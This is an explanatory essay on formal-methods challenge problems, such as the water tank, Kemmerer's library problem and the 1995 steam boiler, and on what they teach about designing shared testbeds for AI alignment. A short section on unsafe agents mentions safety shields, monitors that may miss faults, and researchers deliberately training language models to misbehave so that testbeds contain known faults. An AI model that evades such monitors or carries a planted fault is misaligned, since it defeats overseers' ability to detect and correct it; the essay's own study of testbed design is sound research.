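# Formal-methods challenge problems and their lessons for shared alignment testbeds

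## Formal methods, unsafe AI agents and the practice of setting common problems

A formal method is a way of describing a computer system in a mathematical language, so that people or programs can prove statements about it. Engineers use such methods mostly where a fault would be expensive or deadly, as in railway signalling and aircraft software, though cloud companies and chip makers use them too. Dozens of these methods exist, each with its own notation, tools and supporters. Since the 1980s, the researchers who develop them have set one another common problems. Someone writes the requirements for a machine, such as a steam boiler or an aircraft's landing gear. Each research group then models the machine in its own notation, proves what it can and publishes the result.

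Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also need a way to compare methods. They have many techniques for catching or restraining a misbehaving system but no settled way to compare them. Formal methods, the older field, has nearly forty years of experience with such comparisons, some of it discouraging. The question throughout is how much the design of a common problem determines which methods look good on it.

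### A tank that must not overflow

Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, use a water tank to introduce the basic ideas. The *state* of the tank is the set of quantities that matter at a given moment: the water level x, the flow f (negative when water runs out) and a clock. The tank has a maximum level M. At least once every ε seconds a controller picks a new flow, and it may pick any value that passes the test

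f ≤ (M − x) / ε.

Water then runs at that rate until the controller's next turn. A step from one state to the next is a *transition*.

The level must stay between 0 and M. A property that holds in every state the system can reach is an *invariant*, and it is usually proved by induction. Hoang, in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, explains that this requires proving that the property holds at the start and that every transition from a state with the property leads to a state that also has it. For the tank, we assume that the level is within limits when someone switches it on. In a transition, the water runs for t seconds, where t is at most ε, and the level changes from x to x + f·t. If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise. If f is positive, then f·t ≤ f·ε ≤ M − x, so the new level is at most M. The level cannot fall below 0 because an empty tank stops draining.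 The proof covers infinitely many levels and flows without listing them.

Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 70 litres and the controller gets a turn every 10 seconds, so it may let in up to 3 litres a second. If it picks 3 and its next turn comes 2 seconds late, 36 litres will have come in and the tank will have overflowed by 6. The proof that the tank won't overflow contains no mistake, but it relies on a false *environment assumption*, that the controller always gets its turn on time. It is just as easy to overlook the assumptions that the level sensor is exact, that the valve delivers the chosen flow, and that nobody empties a bucket into the tank. The *environment model* is the part of a formal model that contains such statements about the physical or human surroundings. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues (2024) write in *Formal Methods in Industry* that a proof shows a system correct against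 its specification "at the level of abstraction that it is presented".

### Proving, searching, sampling and refining

The argument above is a small example of *theorem proving*. In practice, the user writes the argument in a formal logic, and a program checks each step and finds some of the steps itself. Theorem provers can handle systems with infinitely many states, but they need a skilled person to guide them. Even the routine parts can take too long. Mitsch and colleagues point out that an algorithm can in principle decide any question about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, which is the kind that arises with tanks and cars, but that its worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

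*Model checking* replaces the argument with a search. If the tank's level is a whole number of litres from 0 to 100 and the flow is a whole number from −5 to 5, there are 1,111 combinations, and a program can check every reachable one. If the designer forgets the test on f, the program returns a *counterexample*, a step-by-step run that ends in an overflow, which is useful for debugging. Ter Beek and colleagues call the technique "push-button", but note that many model checkers do not support unbounded integers or floating-point numbers, and that the number of states multiplies as the model grows. Adding a second tank raises the count to over 1.2 million, and a third raises it to over 1.3 billion.

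*Simulation* and testing run the system many times. A run that overflows proves that a fault exists, but a million runs without an overflow prove very little if the controller in those runs happened to favour small flows. Statistical model checking lies between sampling and exhaustive search. It samples runs and attaches a confidence level to the answer. Ter Beek (2024), in *Formal Methods and Tools Applied in the Railway Domain*, reports that sampling worked well on large models of a train-spacing system. The team had to simplify the model considerably to have a tool compute a safe driving strategy for the same system, because that required exploring all the states.

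*Refinement* is a way of developing a system, and its proofs can use either of the first two techniques. The developer begins with an abstract model in which the level stays between 0 and M. A second model adds the controller and its test, and a third might add a valve with three settings and a sensor that reports late. At each step, the developer proves that the more detailed model does nothing the more abstract one ruled out. Hoang explains that properties proved early then hold in all later models, and that the proof work is spread over several levels of detail.

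### The notations and the ABZ conference

Most of the entries to the common problems use one of a handful of notations:

- Z describes a system's state and the operations on it in set theory and logic. It grew out of Jean-Raymond Abrial's work at Oxford around 1980, and Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, trace how IBM used it on a large transaction-processing product.
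- B, also Abrial's, takes a specification by refinement down to program code; its best-known product is the software of Line 14 of the Paris Metro.
- Event-B, which evolved from B, models a whole system, surroundings included, as events that may occur when their conditions hold. Event-B's *Documentation* describes Rodin, the toolkit that supports it.
- Abstract State Machines (ASM) describe a system as rules that update a state, in a style close to pseudo-code, and a computer can run them.
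- TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language, describes a system by a logical formula about sequences of states.
- Hybrid-system logics combine program steps with differential equations, which makes them the natural home of the water tank. André Platzer's chapter in Glässer, Campos and colleagues' *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (2023) presents the main one, differential dynamic logic, along with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for it that researchers have applied to aircraft collision avoidance.

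VDM and Alloy also come up often. VDM is an older relative of Z that came out of IBM's Vienna laboratory. Alloy is a language whose tool looks for counterexamples up to a size the user chooses.

Ter Beek remarks that no single language or tool has prevailed after decades of use, and outsiders find little help in the literature when choosing one. Ter Beek's group reviewed 328 papers on formal methods for railways and found that many offered only examples or experience reports. When authors choose their own examples, readers cannot tell whether a result reflects a strong method or an easy example. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, add that many of the industrial successes depended on one determined academic who adapted a tool to one partner's software. Their first recommendation is to invest time in case studies that matter to industry.

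The ABZ conference is now the main venue for setting common problems. It began in London in 2008, when the separate ASM, B and Z meetings merged, and the Alloy, VDM and TLA+ communities joined later. Since 2014 it has set an industrial case study for anyone to solve. In the *Preface* by Campos, Glässer and colleagues (2023), the organisers aim to show that the methods apply to real examples and to allow a better comparison of them. Butler, Raschke and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract State Machines, Alloy, B, TLA, VDM, and Z*, likewise hoped for "points of comparison". The two aims are hard to combine, because an author who wants to show what a method can do will pick the part of the problem that suits it, whereas a comparison needs everyone to treat the same part.

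In the 2023 round, two researchers wrote the problem, about software that schedules aircraft landings, and answered almost a hundred questions about it. Five groups submitted solutions, in five different languages, and the reviewers accepted four. So many questions for five submissions suggests that even a careful description leaves a lot open. Wing (1986) had already seen this with the library problem, where putting the short informal text into a formal notation exposed ambiguities, gaps and mistakes.

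| Year | Problem | What the software has to do | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Library | Keep track of books, loans and borrowers | Specification workshop, Monterey |
| 1995 | Production cell | Move metal blanks through a press without collisions | Book of collected solutions |
| 1995 | Steam boiler | Hold the water level within limits although equipment fails | Seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany |
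| 2000 | Light control | Light the rooms of a building | Journal special issue |
| 2014 | Landing gear | Extend and retract an aircraft's wheels | ABZ, Toulouse |
| 2016 | Hemodialysis machine | Clean a patient's blood safely | ABZ, Linz |
| 2018 | Railway | Let trains follow one another more closely | ABZ, Southampton |
| 2020 | Car lights | Control exterior lights and speed | ABZ, Ulm |
| 2023 | Arrival manager | Schedule landings together with human controllers | ABZ, Nancy |
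| 2024 | Lung ventilator | Support a patient's breathing | ABZ, Bergamo |
| 2025 | Highway driving | Keep an autonomous car safe in traffic | ABZ, Düsseldorf |
| 2026 | Planetary rover | Operate a rover on another planet | ABZ, Tokyo |

Researchers continue to use the problems after the conferences that set them. The case-study session at ABZ 2026 included a new model of the car lights problem from 2020. Groups from outside the ABZ family also take part. Keiren (2024), in *ABZ 2024 case study paper published*, reports a model of the lung ventilator in mCRL2, a toolset from a different branch of formal methods. The organisers of an NII Shonan Meeting, a research seminar in Japan, propose to build a shared collection of cases, with the ABZ series as one source.

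The number of solutions varies considerably between problems. The 2018 proceedings contain seven solutions to the railway problem. Schweitzer Online's listing of *Rigorous State-Based Methods* shows two for the rover, one of which is about whether large language models can help write the formal model. Submissions to the conference as a whole also fell, from 60 in 2018 to 25 in 2026, so the drop in solutions may have nothing to do with the rover problem. Still, two solutions allow only a limited comparison.

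### Unsafe agents

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to detect and contain systems that do not. In this field, an *agent* is an AI system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. Examples include a system that steers a simulated car and a language model that runs commands on a computer. An *unsafe agent* is one that breaks a stated safety requirement or was built to break one.

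In the tank example, a neural network trained with a reward for filling the tank quickly could choose the flow. If its choice makes the tank overflow, the network is an unsafe agent with respect to the requirement that the tank must not overflow. The definition depends on the requirement and not on the agent's motives, so an agent that never lets the tank overflow may still be unsafe if the requirement is that the level must not fall below half.

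The textbook controller was one line of mathematics, but the network may consist of millions of learned numbers. Nobody derived it from a specification, so there is no chain of refinements to check. One answer is to leave the network unchanged and put the old test between it and the valve, as a *safety shield* that replaces any flow that is too large with a smaller one before any water moves. The earlier proof covers the shield under the same assumptions about the environment, and a late turn would defeat it just as it defeated the controller. For a language model that answers email, it is often impossible to write such a test, because "do not mislead the user" doesn't refer to a quantity that a program can measure.

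Researchers want common testbeds for unsafe agents partly for the same reason that formal-methods researchers wanted common problems. Two groups that each report success on their own agent, in their own environment, may have solved tasks of very different difficulty. Another reason is that when a monitoring technique raises no alarm, either the agent was harmless or the technique missed something, and only someone who already knows the right answer can tell which. Organisers can ensure they know it by planting the fault themselves, and some alignment researchers deliberately train language models to misbehave for this purpose. Building such agents takes time and computing power, so it makes sense to share them.

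Sharing a problem also means that one group's choices affect everyone's results. Suppose somebody sets the water tank as a common problem. If the text leaves the level a real number and ε an unknown constant, the problem has a one-page proof in a hybrid-system logic, and most model checkers cannot represent it. If the text fixes whole litres and asks for the sequence of steps that leads to an overflow, a model checker finds it in seconds. A request for working valve code favours B. If the organisers supply only a simulator and a trained network, with no equations, provers cannot be used until someone writes a model, and plain testing looks like the best method available. The methods are the same in all four cases. The individual problems can help to show how much of the published record of success and failure comes from choices like these, and whether the organisers of an alignment testbed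 could make them deliberately.

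## Exemplars, benchmarks and competitions, and the library problem as a test of the distinction

A *shared problem*, in the broadest sense, is any task that someone invites several research groups to solve with their own methods. Examples include the library database, the steam boiler, and the suites of programs that engineers use to time computer processors. Some organisers specify only the task, some also specify how to measure success, and some add a deadline and a referee. Specifying more makes results easier to compare, but it also gives the organisers' choices more influence over who does well.

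### Exemplars

In the 1990s, requirements engineers, who study how to find out what software should do, used *exemplar* for the loosest kind of shared problem. An exemplar has a task and a reason for comparing solutions, but no agreed measure of how good a solution is.

An exemplar can give a group something concrete to try a developing method on. It can also set an agenda for a field, let rival methods be compared on common ground, and eventually change how companies build software. One problem can rarely do all of this. As with the ABZ case studies, showing what one method can do conflicts with comparing several. The best problem for setting an agenda is one that nobody can solve yet, but all the methods may fail on it alike, leaving no useful comparison. Companies will want a problem as large and messy as a real project, which few university groups have the resources to work through.

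Researchers should therefore be clear about what success with an exemplar demonstrates. A group that models a library and proves that nobody exceeds the borrowing limit has shown that its notation can express the limit and that its prover can handle the proof. This doesn't show that another notation would have done worse, or that a software company could learn the method in a month.

Yu and Cysneiros ran into this conflict in *Agent-Oriented Methodologies*, when they designed an exemplar for methods of building software from autonomous components. They wanted the strengths of these methods to "shine through", but they also wanted the exemplar to be neutral, so that people could work through it with a conventional method and compare. They therefore described only the application, a system that keeps a patient's medical records for life and helps to manage treatment, and had readers take "software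 agent" to mean any unit of software. But most of their scenarios come from the proposal for a project called Guardian Angel, whose developers had planned it as a set of cooperating agents from the start. For example, the system has to learn the patient's preferences and negotiate appointments with other systems. Agent-oriented methods are designed for this kind of task, so redefining "software agent" does little to make the requirement neutral.

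### Benchmarks and competitions

Sim, Easterbrook and Holt drew a firmer line in 2003, in a paper that challenged software engineers to define benchmarks as a community. Sim, in *Benchmarking*, a talk on the same theory, defines a benchmark as a "standard test or set of tests used to compare alternatives" and gives it three parts:

- The *motivating comparison* is what people want to compare, and why. For TPC-A, a benchmark for database systems, it is cost-effectiveness in settings where the data change often.
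- The *task sample* is a set of problems that stands for the ones users meet in practice. Sim calls this the most controversial part of the design.
- The *performance measures* express how well a technology suits the task. They can be numbers or human judgements.

A community also has to accept the whole as its standard, so no laboratory can create a benchmark by itself. Sim calls a case study that many groups reuse "possibly a proto-benchmark or exemplar" rather than a benchmark, because it has no measure of which group did better.

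A *competition* is an event built around such a test. The organisers set a date, collect the entries, apply the measure themselves and publish a ranking, as in the scored contests between automatic verification tools. A *testbed* is a runnable environment, with its agents and measures, for trying out different methods. It can serve as an exemplar, a benchmark or the basis of a competition.

Sim places benchmarking between controlled experiments and case studies. Other people can repeat a benchmark and compare the results directly, but nobody controls who uses which technology, so a benchmark is a poor way to find out why one entry beat another. This matters a great deal for formal methods, where an entry combines a notation, a tool and a person. If the Z entry is better than the VDM entry, whoever wrote the Z entry may simply be the better modeller.

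Sim and her co-authors observed that a new benchmark often comes with rapid technical progress and a stronger community. Their explanation draws on Thomas Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm, the body of facts and unwritten rules that members of a discipline share. To agree on a benchmark, researchers have to decide which problems matter and what counts as solving them, and Sim notes that these discussions tend to be emotional. On this view, the benefits come more from reaching agreement than from the finished test, so an organiser who writes an excellent benchmark alone and puts it online would miss most of them.

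The evidence for this theory is thin, and *Better Science Through Benchmarking*, Sim's summary of a research grant to test it, calls the theory "preliminary". Sim based it on personal experience and a study of successful benchmarks, including the TREC tests for search systems and the SPEC suite for processors. Without failed benchmarks in the sample, it's hard to tell whether benchmarks speed up a field or whether fields that are already doing well are more able to agree on benchmarks. Sim's prerequisites for benchmarking make the second possibility more plausible. A field should have several competing approaches, people who regard themselves as its members, a habit of collaboration with regular meetings and common data formats, and a tradition of comparing results, including the use of common examples. A field with all of these would probably make good progress even without benchmarks.

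The practical advice holds up better. Sim recommends starting with an exemplar, using it within a research network until the participants understand one another's work, and only then adding measures, which can be "rough and ready" at first. Sim also recommends that a few champions lead the effort and give everyone else many chances to comment, and expects the process to take years and several versions.

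Sim's list of dangers includes committing to a measure too early, and the other dangers on it help explain why that is harmful. Once a score exists, developers tune their tools to it and may sacrifice general performance, which Sim calls overfitting. Companies use the scores in marketing. Research that the benchmark does not reward may stop, at least for a while. An exemplar carries less of these risks because it has no score, but for the same reason almost every entrant can report success.

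### The library problem

R. A. Kemmerer published the library problem in 1985, in an article on testing formal specifications for design errors. The organisers of the 1987 workshop in Monterey included a version of it in their problem set. *A Larch Specification of the Library Problem* (Wing, 1986) reproduces that version, which describes "a small library database" with five groups of transactions in fewer than 200 words. Users can check out or return a copy of a book, add or remove a copy, list the books by an author or on a subject, list what a borrower has out, and find out who last checked out a copy. There are three constraints: every copy is available or checked out, no copy is both, and no borrower has more than a fixed number of books.

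Wing wrote the specification in Larch, a family of languages in which equations describe the data and each operation has conditions that must hold before and after it. A book is a record of its title, author and subject, so two copies of the same book are equal. The books on the shelf form a *multiset*, a collection in which an item can occur more than once, and the books a user has out form an ordinary set, which has no repeats. Wing chose this because of a fourth constraint, that nobody may have two copies of the same book at once. The constraint was in Kemmerer's article but not in the workshop's version, and without it Wing could see no reason to distinguish books from copies. One missing sentence could therefore lead two entrants to choose different data structures.

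With the names simplified, Wing's definitions for a library L and a book b are:

available(L, b) means b ∈ shelf(L)

checkedOut(L, b) means b ∈ all(L) and b ∉ shelf(L)

Here all(L) contains the books on the shelf and those that users have. Suppose the library owns two copies of *Emma* and Ann borrows one. The other copy is still on the shelf, so by these definitions *Emma* is available and not checked out. But Wing's condition for a successful loan is that checkedOut(L, b) holds afterwards. Taken literally, Ann's loan meets that condition only if the second copy also leaves the shelf. Wing clearly didn't intend this, since the accompanying discussion allows other copies to stay available, but the logical version still contains the confusion between a book and a copy.

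Wing mentions the obvious repair, which is to give each copy an identifier of its own. Wooldridge does this in a lecture that specifies a library in Z, where copies have names such as b01 and b02. Returning copy c then has the effect

out′ = out \ {c} and available′ = available ∪ {c},

where the prime marks the state afterwards. If Ann returns b01, nothing happens to b02. The specifier now has to record which copies belong to the same book, however, or there is no way to state the fourth constraint.

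The words "last checked out" are also ambiguous. They could refer only to the user who has the copy now, or also to the most recent borrower of a copy that is back on the shelf, whose name a librarian might want after finding a torn page. Wing chose the narrower reading, and her operation returns an error if the book is available. Her model could not have supported the wider reading, because its state consists of the shelf and the users with their current books. If Ann borrows *Emma* and returns it, the library ends in exactly the same state as if Bob had done so, and an operation that depends only on the state must return the same answer in both cases. To support the wider reading, the specifier would have to add a component last(c), which changes when someone checks out copy c and stays the same when the copy comes back.

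It is also unclear who may borrow. In the workshop's version, only staff can perform check-outs and returns. Wing took this for a mistake and opened both operations to ordinary borrowers, in line with Kemmerer's original article. An entrant who had only the workshop's version could reasonably have assumed that a clerk records the loan for the borrower. The check-out operation then involves two people, as in checkOut(clerk, borrower, copy), and requires the clerk to be a member of staff. Wing's operation has a single user and no such condition.

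### Twelve specifications compared

*A study of 12 specifications of the library problem* (Wing, 1988) compared how twelve solutions dealt with difficulties like these. The main finding was that different approaches to the same informal requirements exposed many of the same problems. Wing used the comparison to illustrate how imprecise natural-language requirements are.

This is mostly a result about the text. If people using a dozen different notations find the same gaps, the gaps are real, and the choice of notation probably made little difference. The study is weaker evidence that formal notation was needed at all. Testing that would have required giving the same 200 words to equally careful people who wrote their answers in plain English, and counting the gaps they found. Pugh (2001) describes rigorous experiments on software design as difficult, expensive and rare, and recommends benchmarks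 and challenge problems as a substitute. Rules for benchmarking have been slow to develop. *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research* (2021) points out that the empirical standards of ACM SIGSOFT, a professional body for software engineers, did not include an explicit checklist for benchmarking.

The choice of notation did have some influence on what specifiers noticed. Kemmerer had specified the library in the language Ina Jo, which has a special clause for a system's initial state but no mechanism for errors. The version of Larch that Wing used has a mechanism for errors but no special clause for the initial state. Wing expected Ina Jo users to consider the initial state routinely and Larch users to overlook it, and found that Larch encouraged thinking about what could go wrong. The workshop's version of the problem omits both how a library is created and what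 happens when a transaction fails, so users of the two languages would tend to notice different omissions. A comparison designed to measure methods could have counted such differences.

The choice of problem mattered more. Wing considered Larch "ideally suited" to the library problem and to the workshop's text-formatting problem. The workshop's set also included a lift and a heating system. Larch's designers had not originally intended it for concurrent systems, and Wing judged it unsuitable for stating that a lift must eventually arrive. A comparison based on the lift alone would have made Larch look weak. Kemmerer's choice of the library may also have favoured some notations. The problem lists transactions and then constraints, and an Ina Jo specification likewise consists largely of state changes and the conditions they must preserve. Because the problem began as an illustration of one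 notation, it very likely suited that notation and its relatives.

By Sim's definition, the library problem is an exemplar. It has a task and, since Monterey, a reason for comparison, but one small database hardly represents what users need, and nobody agreed on a measure. There was also no tradition of comparison, since Wing remarked in 1986 that only a few formal specifications had been published. The 1988 study could have supplied a measure, because it identified the difficulties a good solution should address. Scoring new entries against such a list would still have been awkward. Neither reading of "last checked out" is wrong, so a judge could only give credit for noticing the ambiguity, which anyone who had read Wing's article would do.

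### The complaint about toy examples

Demeyer, Mens and Wermelinger (2001), in *Towards a Software Evolution Benchmark*, complain that case studies in software engineering too often use a "single small toy-example chosen to favour the technique under study". They ask for cases that are representative, so that results apply to other projects of the same kind, and replicable, so that others can obtain everything needed to repeat the work.

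The complaint is about examples that are both flattering and small, and a shared problem fixes only the first fault. Entrants can no longer pick their own example, although whoever writes the problem can still pick a flattering one. Demeyer and colleagues consider small examples the "ideal means to make an initial assessment" of a technique, but useless for judging whether it scales up. Their proposed benchmark for tools that help programmers change existing software ranges from a simulated computer network of fewer than 20 classes, the units of an object-oriented program, to the Mozilla web browser. They insist that everyone who wants a small example use the same one.

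Small problems also make ideas easier to explain. Yu and Cysneiros argue that a familiar example helps newcomers see what a method addresses and how it differs from others. Readers know how borrowing a book works, so they can check Wing's formulas against ordinary experience and notice that something is wrong with the second copy of *Emma*. Non-specialists might miss the same error in a specification of flight software.

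Being representative is harder, even for people who aim for it. When Demeyer and colleagues compared their chosen cases with a list of the characteristics they wanted to cover, they found no embedded or distributed systems and little documentation of the early stages of design. For most of the cases, only the latest release was directly accessible, although the benchmark was about how software changes. The library problem leaves out far more. Loans have no due dates, nothing happens until a user starts a transaction, and no equipment can fail. The requirements of the steam boiler problem include both time and faulty equipment.

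## The steam boiler problem of 1995 and which part of it each method solved

The steam boiler problem seems useful for comparing formal methods because it drew more than thirty solutions, but any comparison depends on *coverage*, the part of the problem that a given solution treats. Two groups that both report success may have proved properties of quite different models of the boiler. The ten-page problem statement includes physics, faulty equipment and a message protocol, so entrants could leave out a lot.

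### From Waterloo to Dagstuhl

Lt Col J. C. Bauer wrote the original text of the steam boiler problem for the Institute for Risk Research at the University of Waterloo. The institute set it as a competition problem for participants in its International Software Safety Symposium. A French nuclear safety institute then passed it to the organisers of a later seminar. Abrial rewrote it as *Steam-Boiler Control Specification Problem*, the version that the entrants received.

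A very similar boiler, probably Bauer's, had already come up at a workshop in Ottawa in June 1993. *Stepwise Development and Verification of a Boiler System Specification* (Bishop, Bruns and Anderson, 1993) specified it in TLA, the logic behind TLA+, and compared the result with the original text. The text did not provide for a pump that sticks in the "on" position, although such a pump can raise the water to the safety limit when little steam is leaving. It also gave no information about the drain valve during operation.

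Abrial, Egon Börger and Hans Langmaack set the problem for a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl from 5 to 9 June 1995. Kiel University's web pages describe the seminar as a "competition" between researchers whom the organisers had invited to represent their methods. The organisers thought that industry would take up formal methods only after a thorough comparison and some unification. They kept the call open after the seminar. According to Schweitzer Online, the book, published in October 1996, contains 21 papers selected from 33 candidates. Kiel University's *Solutions to the Steam Boiler Case Study* lists a dozen texts that are not in the book. Abrial and Börger also contributed their own solutions, in B and in evolving algebras, later renamed Abstract State Machines.

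### What the controller has to do

The boiler produces steam for a turbine, and too much or too little water could damage either of them. Four pumps supply the water. Each takes five seconds to start delivering water but stops immediately, and each has a monitor that reports whether water is flowing. One sensor measures how many litres of water are in the boiler, and another measures the rate at which steam leaves. A valve can drain water, but only before the boiler starts.

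In regular operation, the water should stay between two levels, N1 and N2. Further out are the danger limits M1 and M2. Below M1, the boiler would be in danger after five seconds if steam left at the maximum rate and no water came in, and M2 is the corresponding limit for too much water. Every five seconds the program receives messages from all the equipment, analyses them and sends out its commands. It is always in one of five modes:

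- In *initialization* mode, the program checks that no steam is leaving and uses the pumps and the valve to bring the water between N1 and N2.
- In *normal* mode, everything works and the program keeps the level in that range.
- In *degraded* mode, some equipment has failed but the level sensor still works. The program carries on as before.
- In *rescue* mode, the level sensor has failed and the program has to estimate the level from the steam sensor and the pump monitors.
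- In *emergency stop* mode, the program halts and leaves the plant to others. This happens if the level risks reaching M1 or M2, if a required message is missing, if the steam sensor or a pump monitor fails during rescue, or if the operator sends a stop message three times in a row.

Sixteen of the 28 kinds of message serve only to report failures and repairs or to acknowledge those reports. An entrant who leaves out this error protocol therefore omits more than half of the kinds of message.

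Abrial acknowledged that the text leaned heavily towards one particular implementation, as industrial specifications often do, and that it contained loose ends. Entrants could organise their specifications differently and settle the loose ends themselves. They could also make "simple, even simplistic" decisions about the physics, since the text had no precise model of it. But they had to demonstrate that their specification could be refined into a program close to the functional requirements.

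### Estimating the water level

In rescue mode, the program has to calculate how much water is in the boiler without a level sensor. It needs the same calculation to detect a failed sensor. Abrial suggests formulas for this, and Leßke and Merz use a version of them in their TLA+ solution, *Steam boiler control specification problem*.

Let q be the water in the boiler now, v the current steam rate in litres per second, and T the length of a cycle. The steam rate can rise by at most U1 litres per second every second, so s seconds from now it is at most v + U1·s. Adding this up over the cycle, the boiler loses at most

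vT + ½·U1·T²

litres of water. If the steam rate can fall by at most U2 litres per second every second, the boiler loses at least vT − ½·U2·T². Suppose the valve is shut and the pumps deliver between p_min and p_max litres during the cycle. At the next cycle, the level is then between

lower = max(0, q − vT − ½·U1·T² + p_min)

upper = min(C, q − vT + ½·U2·T² + p_max),

where C is the boiler's capacity.

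The text gives no values for these constants, so this example assumes a boiler that holds 1,000 litres, with a normal range of 400 to 600 and danger limits at 150 and 850. Each pump delivers 5 litres a second, and U1 and U2 are both 2. The level sensor works and reads 500, steam leaves at 10 litres a second, and two pumps are already running. Over five seconds the boiler loses 50 litres of water, give or take 25, and the pumps add 50, so the next reading should be between 475 and 525. If it is 510, the program accepts it and calculates from exactly 510 in the next cycle, so the uncertainty never builds up. If it is 560, which a working sensor could not read, the program goes into rescue mode.

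Now suppose the sensor fails right after the reading of 500. At the next cycle, the program knows only that the level is between 475 and 525. It has to start the lower estimate from the lower figure and the upper estimate from the higher one. If the steam and the pumps stay the same, the result for the cycle after that is

lower = 475 − 50 − 25 + 50 = 450

upper = 525 − 50 + 25 + 50 = 550.

The interval becomes 50 litres wider with every cycle, even if the real level does not move. Four cycles after the last good reading, it fills the normal range. After five, it runs from 375 to 625 litres, and the program can't determine whether the boiler needs more water or less. After fourteen, it reaches both danger limits. If a pump monitor also failed, that pump might have delivered anything from 0 to 25 litres in a cycle, and the text requires an emergency stop.

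Abrial's list of cases has a question mark beside the case where the interval is wider than the normal range, and suggests that the program might do nothing. Leßke and Merz treat the situation as dangerous and stop the boiler, as do Butler, Sekerinski and Sere (1996) in *An Action System Approach to the Steam Boiler Problem*. With the numbers above, their controllers would shut down 25 seconds after the last good reading, while one that followed Abrial's suggestion could keep going for about 70. The text permits both. A test of how long the boiler keeps running would therefore rank these solutions very differently, for reasons unrelated to TLA+ or action systems.

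The formulas also reflect a choice to use only the steam reading from the start of each cycle. If the rate is 10 litres a second at both the start and the end, it can't have been rising the whole time. A program that used both readings would need to allow for only 12.5 litres of error in each direction instead of 25, and could stay in rescue mode for about twice as long.

### Sensor failures that look like normal readings

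So far, the program has always detected that its sensor was broken. Suppose the sensor sticks at 500 while two pumps run and steam leaves at 14 litres a second. The boiler loses 70 litres per cycle and gains 50, so the real level falls by 20. Starting from 500, the program accepts any next reading between 455 and 505. The stuck sensor sends 500, so the program accepts it, in this cycle and every later one. The program stays in normal mode with a reading in the middle of the normal range. Less than 90 seconds after the sensor sticks, the real level falls below the lower danger limit.

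The tighter estimate would catch this case, because its upper bound is 492.5. But if steam leaves at 12 litres a second, the level falls by only 10 litres per cycle and the upper bound is 502.5, so the stuck sensor goes unnoticed again. A better formula can detect smaller faults, but some will always be too small to detect.

Leßke and Merz proved that the program's bounds contain the true values as long as its information about failures is accurate. They also concluded that there is not enough independent information to detect sensor failures reliably. An error that grows slowly stays within the expected range, and the program may eventually report a failure in another device that is working. This was so even though their controller has more information than the problem text provides. In their model, the pumps report how much water they delivered, whereas the pump monitors in the text report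 only whether water is flowing.

Butler and colleagues linked their program to a simulator of the boiler. Their experiments revealed no programming errors, but they did show that the program could not detect a failed gauge when the simulator kept sending its old value. Butler and colleagues had decided against the consistency check that the problem text suggests. They argued that if two gauges disagree, the program may blame the wrong one, and that it may also miss a failure for a long time. Such a check can only make safe operation more probable, and their method could not reason about probabilities.

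The 1993 safety proof by Bishop and colleagues depends on a similar condition, that every failed device produces readings that are inconsistent in some way. They pointed out that a meter stuck at zero gives consistent readings whenever zero is expected. They recommended several level sensors and a shutdown system with its own sensors and hardware. An entrant in 1995 could hardly have adopted these measures, because Abrial intended the points he left open to concern the system's organisation and not its physical properties.

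This is probably the most important result in the collection for a real boiler. The problem is in the plant's design, so better programming of the controller would not remove it. The result is also hard to state precisely without modelling both the boiler and the controller, and some entrants didn't model the boiler.

### What eight solutions cover

*Action systems* describe a system as a set of actions, each of which may happen when its condition holds. Butler and colleagues began with a single model of the controller and the boiler together, in which the controller reads the water level directly. They added gauge failures and messages by refinement, split the model in two and wrote about 170 lines of Pascal from the controller half. They also changed some requirements. They treated a transmission error as a gauge failure, although the text requires an emergency stop. They also added the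 condition that the valve be shut before regular operation begins, which is reasonable but which they could not find in the text.

B and action systems have a similar mathematical basis, and Abrial's B solution also uses refinement to structure the requirements. But Butler and colleagues say it models only the controller. Leßke and Merz agree, and say the same of the solution in evolving algebras. They consider both solutions less detailed than their own. Both groups were describing solutions that competed with theirs.

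HyTech is a model checker for systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change. In *Using HyTech to synthesize control parameters for a steam boiler*, Henzinger and Wong-Toi (1996) approximated the boiler with two simpler models with linear behaviour. They verified controllers for these models and used HyTech to calculate suitable values for the control parameters. Unlike a proof about given values, this result helps an engineer who still has to choose them. However, *The Steam-Boiler of R. Abrial*, which presents a later solution from Inria, the French computer science institute, notes that the HyTech model ignores most of the error protocols and that these protocols make the specification complex.

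The later solution gives an idea of how large a model becomes when it includes the protocols. Inria's researchers covered all the requirements, with three pumps instead of four, in Lustre, a language for programs that react in fixed cycles. Their model has 7 real-valued variables and 63 others that are either Boolean or take a few named values. Even if all 63 were Boolean, they would have more than nine billion billion combinations. Leaving out the protocols probably made it practical to analyze the continuous part automatically.

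Duval and Cattel (1996), in *Specifying and verifying the Steam Boiler Problem with SPIN*, used a model checker for communicating processes. They built several increasingly complete models and checked both safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). The most detailed model handles failures of the pumps, the pump monitors and both sensors. They also wrote a Lustre solution. Leßke and Merz report that the SPIN and Lustre solutions both implement an earlier version of their own TLA+ specification, so three of the papers in the book share one design and can't count as independent attempts.

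*Assertional Specification and Verification using PVS of the Steam Boiler Control System* (Vitt and Hooman, 1996) derives a program step by step from a top-level specification and uses the theorem prover PVS to check each step. A French team from the École Normale Supérieure and the utility Électricité de France wrote an *algebraic specification*, which describes data and operations with axioms. They focused largely on the text of the problem, looking for inconsistencies and unresolved points and recording which axioms depended on their own interpretation of an unclear passage.

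| Method | What the entrants modelled | What they left out or changed | What they proved or produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+, Leßke and Merz | Controller, boiler, sensor failures, messages | No running program; pumps report litres delivered | Detailed controller refines the abstract one; bounds are right if failure reports are |
| Action systems, Butler and colleagues | Controller and boiler, gauge failures | No detection of gauge failures; transmission errors count as gauge failures | Level is safe at each cycle if failure reports are right; Pascal program |
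| B, as described by Butler and colleagues | Controller | Boiler | Requirements structured by refinement |
| Evolving algebras, as described by Leßke and Merz | Controller | Boiler; some of the detail | Refinement to executable code |
| Algebraic specification | Requirements, as axioms | Program design was not the aim | Loose ends identified; interpretations traceable to axioms |
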